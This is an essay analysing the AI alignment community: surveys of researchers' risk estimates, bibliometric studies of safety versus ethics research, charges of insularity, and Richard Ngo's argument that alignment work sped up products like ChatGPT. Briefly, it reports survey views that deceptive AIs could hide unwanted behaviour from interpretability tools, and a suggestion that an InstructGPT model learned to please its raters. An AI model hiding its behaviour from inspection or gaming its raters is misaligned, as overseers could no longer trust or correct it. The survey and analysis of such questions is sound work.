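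Voters and panellists also differed about interpretability. About 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings. The panel averaged +0.4, with a spread of 2.6. One panellist agreed only for cases where developers put strong pressure on the model in training or give it great influence over the training of its successors. Another said it depended on the specifics. The voters may have been too confident, or the panellists may have been answering a more careful version of the question. The two figures also measure different things, since the 84% includes everyone who agreed even slightly, while the panel's average reflects how strongly its members agreed or disagreed.

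The voters and the panel agreed on some questions. Only 3 of 73 voters thought s-risk research was on track, and the panel also leaned against that view. The most popular statement, supported by 89% of voters, was that compassion should be one of the qualities alignment promotes in AI. CaML did not put that statement to the panel, and its mission may have attracted voters who already agreed.

Ambiguous wording made the poll results hard to interpret. Forum voters split most sharply over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML noticed that people who agreed tended to compare the attention such suffering gets with how much suffering there is, while those who disagreed compared it with how little most people care, so both could be right. A commenter on CaML's poll complained that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions,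 and another voter changed an answer "quite a lot" after learning what CaML had meant. A vote near zero could also mean either that the voter held a settled middle position or that the voter didn't know.

### What an average can hide

An invented example shows how much a single average can leave out. Suppose that a community consists of five groups of equal size, and that their average P(doom), a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is 90%, 60%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The overall average is

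(90 + 60 + 30 + 15 + 5) / 5 = 40%.

A journalist who wrote that the community puts the risk at 40% would be describing almost no one's view, because no group gives that estimate. The nearest group's estimate is 10 percentage points away, and the furthest is 50.

The average also depends on who answers. Suppose that the most pessimistic group is especially keen on surveys and supplies half the sample, while the other four share the remaining half equally. The average becomes

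0.5 × 90 + 0.125 × (60 + 30 + 15 + 5) = 58.75%,

or about 59%. It has risen by 19 points although nobody has changed their mind. The averages *within* the groups stay the same, as long as the people who answer are typical of their own group. This is a good reason to publish results group by group.

Now go back to equal groups and suppose that people within each group also differ, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits neatly into two parts. The part between groups comes from the distances between each group's average and the overall 40%:

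(50² + 20² + 10² + 25² + 35²) / 5 = 970.

The part within groups is 10², or 100. The total is 1,070, and 970 of it, or 91%, lies between the groups.

This percentage measures how much information is lost by saying only "the alignment community". If someone knows only that a person belongs to the community, the best guess of that person's P(doom) is 40%, which will typically be wrong by about 33 points (the square root of 1,070). Someone who also knows the person's group can guess that group's average and will typically be wrong by only 10 points. Knowing the group therefore removes 91% of the squared error.

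Researchers can also disagree just as much without the label hiding large differences between groups. Suppose that the five groups average 44, 42, 40, 38 and 36% on another question, with a spread of 30 points inside each. A guess at one researcher's answer based on the community's average would still be wrong by about 30 points, but knowing the researcher's group would hardly improve it, because less than 1% of the variance lies between the groups. A writer should still say that opinions vary, but would gain little by replacing "the alignment community" with the names of the five groups.

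The percentage therefore applies only to a particular question and way of dividing people. It is also meaningful only if each group has a reasonable number of people. Dividing CaML's 14 panellists into 14 groups of one, for example, would put all of the variance between groups.

The same calculation can be done roughly for some of the real surveys. Going by Field's averages, a person's type of job accounts for about a fifth of the variance in answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but only about 1% on whether AIs will develop self-preservation drives. When the AE Studio respondents are split by whether they had published a paper, support for a pause is 55% in one group and 75% in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, this difference accounts for only about 4% of the variance, because people disagreed so much within each group.

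### P(doom) in two real samples

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an average answer of about 40%, with respondents from MIRI averaging 80% and those from OpenAI about 21%.

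Only five people in Bensinger's survey gave MIRI as their employer, but without them the average would have been about 35%. A similar survey of 75 people at around the same time, with only one known respondent from MIRI, had an average of 23% and a median of 10%. The number of MIRI staff cannot explain the whole difference, because Bensinger's average was still 28% when he left out both MIRI staff and everyone who had not named an employer.

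The form of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference between the surveys. Bensinger asked people to write down a probability. The other survey gave them a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have given respondents the impression that low answers were more normal. Bensinger's colleagues and acquaintances also knew he considered the risk high, and some may have raised their answers as a result.

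A more recent survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, reports the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026 and agreed to share their responses. They put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 34% on average, with a median of 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

Some of that spread comes from respondents understanding "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not make the future bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different numbers.

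The organisers did not report results for groups like Ngo's five clusters, so nobody can say how much of the variance lies between them. They did find a weak correlation (-0.25) between estimates of risk and estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, so timelines account for only about 6% of the variance in risk estimates.

Timelines were more closely related to what respondents wanted the field to work on. The average respondent leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which surprised the organisers. This nearly neutral average combined two groups with opposing views. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

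One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Before answering the survey, some guests had also read memos arguing for more work on human takeovers using AI, which came out as the category most in need of resources. An organiser replied that it was fair to select people concerned about existential risk for such an event, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Ngo objected that even a balanced guest list would mix a few real leaders with many people who have much less influence.

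Medians can also hide disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round study of 272 experts, found that their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial". But the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, which is the question that divides alignment researchers most.

### Which differences could come from sampling

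The surveys establish that people who work on AI risk hold very different views about how likely a catastrophe is. The samples from 2021 and 2026 both contain people near the bottom of the scale and people near the top, and differences in wording are unlikely to explain a range from 5% to 95%. Biased sampling can't easily explain it either, because it mainly distorts how common a view appears, not whether anyone holds it. How many people hold each view is much less certain, so the averages of 40%, 23% and 34% cannot show whether the field became more or less worried over those five years.

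MIRI's pessimism also looks real. Five answers would normally be weak evidence, but MIRI was a small organisation, and its leaders express the same pessimism in public. Field's finding that safety researchers take catastrophic risk more seriously than other AI experts is just as believable, because few people choose a career preventing a disaster they think is exaggerated. The estimated size of that difference depends on seven people and could easily be wrong.

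The panel's greater enthusiasm for s-risk work most likely comes from how CaML chose its members. The members' doubts about whether AIs can defeat interpretability tools may reflect expertise, but with 14 people they could also be due to chance. The majority for a pause in 2024 remains after the only correction anyone has tried, but AE Studio could not know what the people who ignored its LessWrong post thought.

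None of these surveys reports which cluster on insiders' maps each respondent belonged to, so they can't show how much of the disagreement is between clusters. A better survey would record each respondent's job, employer and kind of work, include enough people from each group, and report each group's answers separately. It would also need to include academics who publish on safety but don't read LessWrong, since they wouldn't see a recruitment post there.

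## What outside studies of publications, networks and culture show

Surveys cover only the people who answer them. Researchers also leave a record of what they write, whom they write with and where they meet, which anyone can study without relying on how they describe themselves.

### What the papers and posts are about

*Understanding AI alignment research* by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) was an early attempt to analyse the field's writing by computer. Two of the five authors worked at the alignment company Conjecture, so they were not complete outsiders. They wanted to help newcomers find their way around a field that published in forum posts, blogs and interview transcripts as well as papers. They collected all of these but mainly analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review). They chose the preprints by extending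 a 2020 list by hand.

A language model converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts on similar subjects. A standard clustering method then sorted the texts into five groups. Kirchner and colleagues checked who wrote most in each group and which words recurred, then named the groups.

| Group | Texts | Subject | Most frequent authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI that acts in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel |
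| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant |
| Tool alignment | 593 | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks |
| AI governance | 383 | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo, Allan Dafoe |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | Stuart Armstrong, Steven Byrnes |

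The groups probably match real specialities, because different people dominated different groups even though the language model had no access to the authors' names. But the groups' authors overlap, and Armstrong was among the five most frequent in four of them. The groups are unrelated to Ngo's five clusters, which sort people by outlook.

Counting texts gives a distorted picture of the people who write them. Armstrong, Garrabrant and Abram Demski are named up to 343 times in total on the 988 foundations texts, so these three writers could account for a third of the largest group. The count also includes Levine and Abbeel, robotics researchers at Berkeley, whom few writers who mention "the alignment community" would have in mind.

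Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the alignment preprints from other papers that those preprints cited, which is hard because many of the cited papers are also about AI. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. It reliably classified 1,000 quantum physics papers as not alignment research. These results suggest that by 2022 alignment research had a recognisable subject matter but blurred edges. However, the classifier was trained on a hand-made list, so it applies the compilers' judgement to new papers without testing whether that judgement is right.

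*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers on agent foundations fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and the share on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. The share on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60% over the same period, as companies released chatbots that people tried to misuse.

The decline of agent foundations is smaller than it looks. The 2020 percentages would fit a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. If the same few people had kept writing six papers a year while everyone else wrote hundreds, their share would still have fallen to around 1%. Theorists also tend to publish on the Alignment Forum, as Kirchner and colleagues found, and a count of papers leaves out those posts.

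How broad the field looks depends on where people search. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, then discarded any that did not give safety as a motive or that applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383 of 2,783. The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes corrigibility.

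Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They think equating AI safety with existential risk excludes people with other reasons for working on it, misleads the public, and turns those who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. Their result follows partly from their method, since a search for "robust" will find engineers who study robustness, and they left out the forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Still, an engineer who wants an image classifier to work on blurry photographs can publish safety research with no connection to LessWrong or effective altruism.

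The simplest definition of AI safety would go further and include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this definition appealing in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), but point out that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Under this definition, research on biased hiring software would be part of AI safety, and AI ethics would not be a separate field to compare with it.

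### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained a safety or ethics keyword and that a language model then judged relevant. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They labelled each author based on the keywords in all of that author's papers.

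They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, with a tie between any two who had written together. Their main finding is that 83.1% of these ties connect people in the same field. The share is lower for each field separately, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts as a cross-field tie for both. All three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the ties would be between the two fields.

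That calculation has no category for authors in between, yet 2,328 of the 4,564 (51%) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these authors out of the headline figure or to have assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the figure omits the people most likely to work across the divide. If they assigned them to a side, many of the ties counted as "within" a field involve people who work in both. Co-authors also share some of the papers that determine their labels, which makes them look more alike. For example, two people who have written only the same two papers will always get the same label.

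A less direct measure shows a smaller divide. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a pattern common to many networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

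AI ethics and AI safety papers also rarely discuss each other's field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Only 59 papers both engaged with the other field and tried to connect the two, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the safety approach, but that was more than four times the rate at which safety papers rejected the ethics approach.

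Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot detect refusal. A paper on noisy training data may have no reason to mention ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was modest until they read its explanations and reconsidered, so the check was not fully independent.

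Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and how an AI could learn human values. They overlap most directly on values. A paper that connects the fields might examine whose feedback a safety method, such as training on human feedback, should use. One that rejects the other field might argue that nobody can combine conflicting values into a single target. The fields rarely overlap on robustness to attack, which none of those 91 papers addressed.

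Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about why collaboration is hard. They recruited mostly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious four risks were, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. They differed more over methods. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions that use it, saw more value in studies with human participants than technical researchers did. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group.

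Part of the reason is practical. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks planned to study AI's effects on people "while on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". Another interviewee felt the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

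A "technical" researcher here may work on fairness or privacy rather than safety. People who attend such a conference are probably more interested in the other field than their colleagues are, so the typical technical researcher may collaborate even less than those who attended.

### Whether "Ethics" and "Alignment" are communities

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who worry about AI's effects on society objected that it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm that AI companies were already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that disputes like this have led people to see two camps where there are many more positions.

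They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes. In the stereotype, people in Ethics care about bias and inequality, blame society for them and think AI is overhyped, while people in Alignment care about extinction, expect a technical solution and believe the hype. The names are misleading because concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and a biased policing system is a safety problem for the people arrested because of it.

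Bristow and colleagues list many questions people disagree on, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, and whether models that anyone can download are dangerous. They argue that people's answers do not divide them into two camps. Members of both supposed camps also tend to distrust AI companies and to support many of the same regulations. Treating them as opposing sides makes cooperation harder, because people start to judge a proposal by who made it.

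They find differences. The most important is probably how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control, since this affects what they consider urgent and how they would spend money. People closer to the Alignment stereotype tend to think about the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those closer to Ethics prioritize people who already carry most of the burdens. The two groups also come from different academic disciplines. Bristow and colleagues describe them as having distinct cultures only "to the extent that they describe coherent communities".

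They support their case with examples and published arguments, but do not measure how common the mixed positions are. Roytburg and Miller's count gives them some support, since half of the authors with several papers had used both vocabularies. Ethics research also differs by venue. *Whose Safety?* reports that almost half of ethics papers at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy. At the specialist ethics conferences, many are about governance, public participation and accountability, which the machine learning conferences rarely cover.

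### The evidence for a social core

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) come closer to describing a single community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people drawn together by effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and existential risk now form one "epistemic community", with clearly defined, shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, research papers, and prize competitions.

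They illustrate the process with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers from the forums about making such models safer. In 2022 a foundation connected to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many such activities. The foundation closed when his company went bankrupt, but the community carried on, which suggests that it did not depend on a single donor.

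Ahmed and colleagues deliberately described only this community, so their study is good evidence that a core exists but of little use for estimating how much alignment research happens outside it. A talk announcement from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, mentions a companion study of people working on alignment and describes alignment as a sub-field of AI safety. These researchers therefore did not treat the alignment community and the AI safety community as the same.

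Some of the clearest evidence comes from funding. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an employee of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, lists some of the projects their team has supported. They include university groups, the career adviser 80,000 Hours, the training programmes MATS and BlueDot Impact, the Constellation office and the events of the research organisation FAR.AI. One funder can therefore help to pay for a newcomer's first discussion group, career advice, training and desk. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

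People in the core often know one another well. Many live in or near San Francisco or London, and colleagues may also be housemates or partners. They use terms such as "timelines" and "P(doom)" that outsiders have to learn. To join the Alignment Forum, people have to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough, so the forum can include unpaid writers and leave out engineers who align models for a living.

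### The charge of insularity

Critics think such a close-knit group will miss its own mistakes. Some, whom Bristow and colleagues associate with the Ethics camp, complain that most of the group's members are highly educated white men who cannot speak for society as a whole, however impartial they try to be. Others object to the research. According to Transformer, specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability don't engage seriously with the established conferences and tend to reinvent old methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with experiments on ape language fifty years ago, in which enthusiasts read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They wrote that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

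Defenders mainly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. Defenders can also point out that academics dismissed the subject as fringe until quite recently, so researchers had few colleagues outside their own circle. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Some overworked reviewers pass papers to ChatGPT, a practice so common that ICML has publicly condemned it.

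These are good reasons to post early and to work with friends, but they do not justify avoiding outside reviewers once a result is public. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The first answer is close to what the critics allege. Forum readers give quick and detailed criticism, but people who have never heard of the forum cannot add theirs.

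*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study that looked for evidence of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone and was proposing a code of conduct that requires independent verification. A more basic problem is that a paper announcing a new result can hardly cite a replication of it. A fairer test would follow each claim for a few years to see whether anyone outside the group had checked it, and do the same for ordinary machine learning papers.

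The charge of insularity seems fair to the core. It is much less fair to alignment or safety research as a whole, because most recent safety papers have no visible connection to the core's organisations or funders.

### Close ties do not mean agreement

Bristow and colleagues deny that people's beliefs fall into two camps, while Ahmed and colleagues find a community with its own institutions. Both can be largely right, because people who share funders, friends and websites can have different opinions.

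In the texts that Kirchner and colleagues analysed, Byrnes, Christiano and Ngo were among the five most frequent authors on value alignment. They wrote about similar problems and posted on the same forum, but have disagreed publicly about how dangerous AI is, which research helps and what counts as alignment. The software grouped their texts because they used similar language, which people also need when they disagree.

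People can also agree without having any contact. Bo and colleagues' respondents rated risk similarly even though their disciplines seldom work together. A network shows who could easily influence whom, and may help explain why an idea or a word spread quickly. A researcher still has to ask the people in it, or read what they wrote, to find out whether they believe the idea.

The claim that the core has common values is harder to assess. Most of its members probably agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and that reasoning and evidence can show how to prevent one. Someone with those values could join Anthropic, campaign to shut it down, or prove theorems about corrigibility, so we can infer little from the shared values about what a particular member wants to happen next.

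### Who is missing from the data

None of these methods captures work inside AI companies well. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Published work therefore gives an incomplete and biased picture of what companies know. It also leaves out most of the people who train commercial models to behave well.

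Kirchner and colleagues included thousands of forum posts, which gave great weight to a few people who post constantly. Both studies by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left forum posts out, and Roytburg and Miller excluded both forum posts and preprints. Someone who posts often on the Alignment Forum but publishes nowhere else would be prominent in the first study and absent from the others.

These studies can miss researchers outside the English-speaking world in different ways. Roytburg and Miller's network can include a scientist in Beijing who presents a paper in English at ICML, but not one who publishes only in Chinese. Neither is likely to appear in a study of English-language forums and their career advice. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 91% of respondents lived in North America or Europe. Chinese companies make the best AI models that anyone can download, so a great deal of practical alignment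 work must be happening in China, but none of these studies can show whether the people doing it consider themselves part of an alignment community.

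## Whether the community can be praised or blamed as one actor

People who share funders and forums can still disagree about nearly everything, so it is hard to say what they have done together. But Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that the alignment community failed as a group, and he counts himself among those who failed. He makes this argument in *What just happened?*, a series planned as five posts that began in the summer of 2026.

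### Ngo's accusation

According to Ngo, the community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but some of its members did nearly the opposite, helping to build larger language models and turn them into products while calling this alignment research. Most of the others said nothing in public because they were afraid to criticise powerful people and because community norms required them to assume that everyone was arguing honestly.

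Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal. He thinks nobody should entrust great power to people who do this, or to communities that let them get away with it. He concludes that the alignment community has "lost any moral right to try to gain power on ...".

Ngo's conclusion depends more on whether a single group made the plan, broke it and failed to object than on whether faster AI has been bad for the world, which he does not claim to know. If one group made the plan, another built the chatbots and a third kept quiet, then nobody may have broken their word.

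### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Ngo's main example is learning from human feedback, the training method that made language models follow instructions. Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing several ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Christiano, for instance, proposed combining many AIs that imitate humans into a more capable system that would still be safe. Learning from human feedback was supposed to be a first step. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reports that everyone working on it acknowledged it probably wouldn't work on superhuman models, because people could not reliably judge such models' answers.

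In Ngo's account, the next step mostly never happened, while the engineering advanced quickly. Researchers used human feedback to teach AIs simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that followed instructions. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed for larger models, partly because people could only discuss human values with a model that was good enough at language. Another team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Its supporters called it alignment work because a model that can look things up should be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT took its question-and-answer format from WebGPT and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code.

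DeepMind and Anthropic also trained chatbots on human feedback and presented the work as alignment. Anthropic argued in its first paper that it was time to "tackle alignment directly" by training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. No such assistant existed yet, so the alignment work required Anthropic to build one.

Researchers disagree about how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thinks a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo counters with OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to an imitation-trained model more than a hundred times larger. Beth Barnes objected that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters, and Ngo accepted that this might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. But even if Christiano is right about the method, people who considered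 themselves alignment researchers did a good deal of the work that led to ChatGPT.

Not everyone in the alignment community approved of WebGPT. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument for it was obviously bad.

### Did alignment lose ground?

One reader's default explanation was that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and that anyone who drew attention to human-level AI was bound to inspire some people to race towards it. If so, the community could have followed its plan faithfully and still ended up roughly where it is now.

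Another reader objected to the word "pessimization", arguing that to show the community made alignment worse, Ngo would have to compare the present with a world in which the community never existed. The reader thought people in that world would probably know less about alignment by the time AI reached its present abilities. A more sympathetic reader agreed, but still thought the community had done worse than it would have by refusing to work on capabilities. That charge is much easier to believe than the charge that alignment is worse off than if the community had never existed.

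Ngo answers that nobody can reliably evaluate such alternative histories, and that he is more concerned with how people justified themselves. His best example is the "overhang" argument. An overhang is a stock of unused potential, such as computer chips not yet used for AI. The argument is that if researchers hold back now, someone will use up the stock later and AI will improve dangerously fast. Ngo complains that people used this argument to justify speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow things down later.

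A defender replied that the argument had always been about how many months people will have with nearly dangerous AI before it becomes truly dangerous, not about when powerful AI arrives. That period will be longer if it begins while chips are scarce. The argument is coherent, but the defender conceded that impressive AI also attracts investment in chips, which could shorten the period again. Readers can't tell from the argument alone whether a researcher who made it believed it sincerely or used it as an excuse.

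Alignment and capabilities are also hard to separate in practice. A researcher who worked on the paper *Safetywashing* told Ngo that scores on about half the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with general capability. With measures like these, it is hard to carry out a plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities, or to prove that somebody broke it.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, gave the most careful reply from inside a company. Marks would have made many of the same choices as Christiano and agreed that, if they did more harm than good, it would be time to change course. But Marks thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to nothing. Today's models could cause a great deal of havoc and mostly don't, for example, and they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better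 than expected, but put most of this down to luck. That seems uneven, because if the past is too uncertain to credit the community for what went well, it is also too uncertain to blame the community for what went badly. Ngo's charge that people fooled themselves doesn't depend on results, but it needs evidence about particular people.

Others defended Anthropic's existence, arguing that it has done more alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and that it would probably support a pause. Ngo worries that this defense becomes circular, because a company that wants power to do good can start to count its own power among the good things it has achieved. He would think better of Anthropic if it had made a scientific breakthrough in alignment.

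### Who is left in the group

Ngo himself distinguishes between groups in the community. In the second post, he writes that the plan did little to guide MIRI. Its staff chose research by asking what they still couldn't solve if the problem were far simpler, and they warned readers against looking for direct applications. In his view, the plan became important only when effective altruists entered the field and began to justify research by its expected consequences.

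Wei Dai, a longtime participant in LessWrong discussions, thinks MIRI had a very different plan, which around 2013 was to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Wei Dai believes that in 2016 MIRI still meant to build an AI itself, though perhaps a more limited one, because it had not clearly retracted the plan and a former employee later described a recruiting drive. Ngo replied that the plan would have failed harmlessly, since its first step was to understand what an agent is. Wei Dai was mainly arguing that people are bad at strategy, including those at MIRI. But if this history is right, the oldest organisation in the field wanted to build the AI itself, which makes it hard to say that the whole community made one plan and then betrayed it.

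Ngo also partly exempts campaigners for a pause from blame. *What just happened?* credits them with avoiding some of the failures, "in particular everyone else's lack of courage", but Ngo doubts that they think clearly enough about politics. He also believes that the best researchers have kept their distance from the community. The blame therefore falls mainly on the companies' safety teams, Open Philanthropy and the people around them, a much smaller group than most readers will picture from the phrase "the alignment community".

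Ngo says that the term "AI safety" is now "mainly useful for describing a social cluster". The members of such a cluster may share a fault, such as timidity, but the cluster can't adopt a plan.

A commenter on his second post wrote that the alignment community as an entity is not "a very relevant actor", because it has lost the ability to steer. The commenter appears to be Ngo himself, since the remark continues his side of an exchange. He made much the same point to Marks with an analogy. In it, a group foresees the First World War and tries to prevent it, but its warnings inspire the great powers to set up weapons laboratories. Some of the group's leaders go to work there, hoping to make the weapons more precise and so spare civilians. Ngo says that such a faction is dead, because nobody can tell its sincere members from those who are making excuses or lying.

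So Ngo blames the community for its past while doubting that it can still act. These views are compatible, just as a bankrupt company can still owe money, but only if the community was once able to act.

### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives the best-known account of when a group can act. In their account, a group is an agent if it is organised so that it has its own beliefs and aims and reliably acts on them. To be a fit target for blame, it must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

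A group can have trouble forming consistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose three alignment researchers in 2020 are deciding whether to criticise OpenAI's work on human feedback. They vote on two claims: that the work will greatly speed up AI, and that alignment researchers should publicly criticise any work that does so. The first researcher accepts both claims and wants to criticise OpenAI. The second accepts only the first claim and the third accepts only the second, so neither wants to. Each claim passes by two votes to one, but criticising OpenAI, which follows from the two claims, is rejected by two votes to one.

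List and Pettit use cases like this to show that a group that adopts the majority view on every question may contradict itself. To stay consistent, it needs a different procedure, such as voting only on the premises or letting a chair decide. The example also shows why silence can mislead. Most of these researchers believe the work is dangerous and most believe in criticising dangerous work, yet two of the three have an honest reason to keep quiet.

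A company has such a procedure, and a profession often has one for at least some questions. For example, the General Medical Council sets standards for British doctors and can stop a doctor from practising, even though British doctors don't act as a single group.

| | OpenAI | British doctors | The alignment community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a common view? | The board and managers | The General Medical Council, on standards | Nobody |
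| Who can act on it? | Managers, with the company's staff and money | The council, within its legal powers | Each organisation, for itself |
| Who can expel a member? | The company, by firing them | The council, by striking them off its register | Nobody, though a forum can ban a user and a funder can end a grant |

The alignment community fairly clearly fails this test. One commenter on *What just happened?* complained that AI safety has no boss, so junior people copy whatever the highest-status researcher is doing without knowing why. The commenter imagined merging Constellation, METR, Redwood Research, MATS and several others into one organisation, which would be a group agent, with a head who decided how hostile to be towards the AI companies. Another commenter, writing about effective altruism and LessWrong, said there is "no actual community."

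Turnover makes the problem worse. OpenAI is still responsible for what it did in 2022, even though many of its staff have left, because the company still exists. An unorganised group has no lasting institution to hold responsible in this way. The AI safety field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so most of the people in it today probably arrived after ChatGPT came out and can't be blamed for helping to build it or for not objecting beforehand.

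### Blame without organisation

Some philosophers think even unorganised groups can deserve blame. Virginia Held (1970), in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, imagines strangers on an underground train who watch one passenger attack another, though together they could easily stop it. Held thinks they are to blame if any reasonable person could see what to do. If it isn't obvious, they may still be to blame for not organising themselves to decide what to do.

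In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), Joel Feinberg describes a robber holding up a train carriage full of passengers. They could overpower him if they all rushed him at once, but he might shoot the first to move. Nobody can fairly demand that any particular passenger go first, but Feinberg thinks something is wrong with a group in which nobody does.

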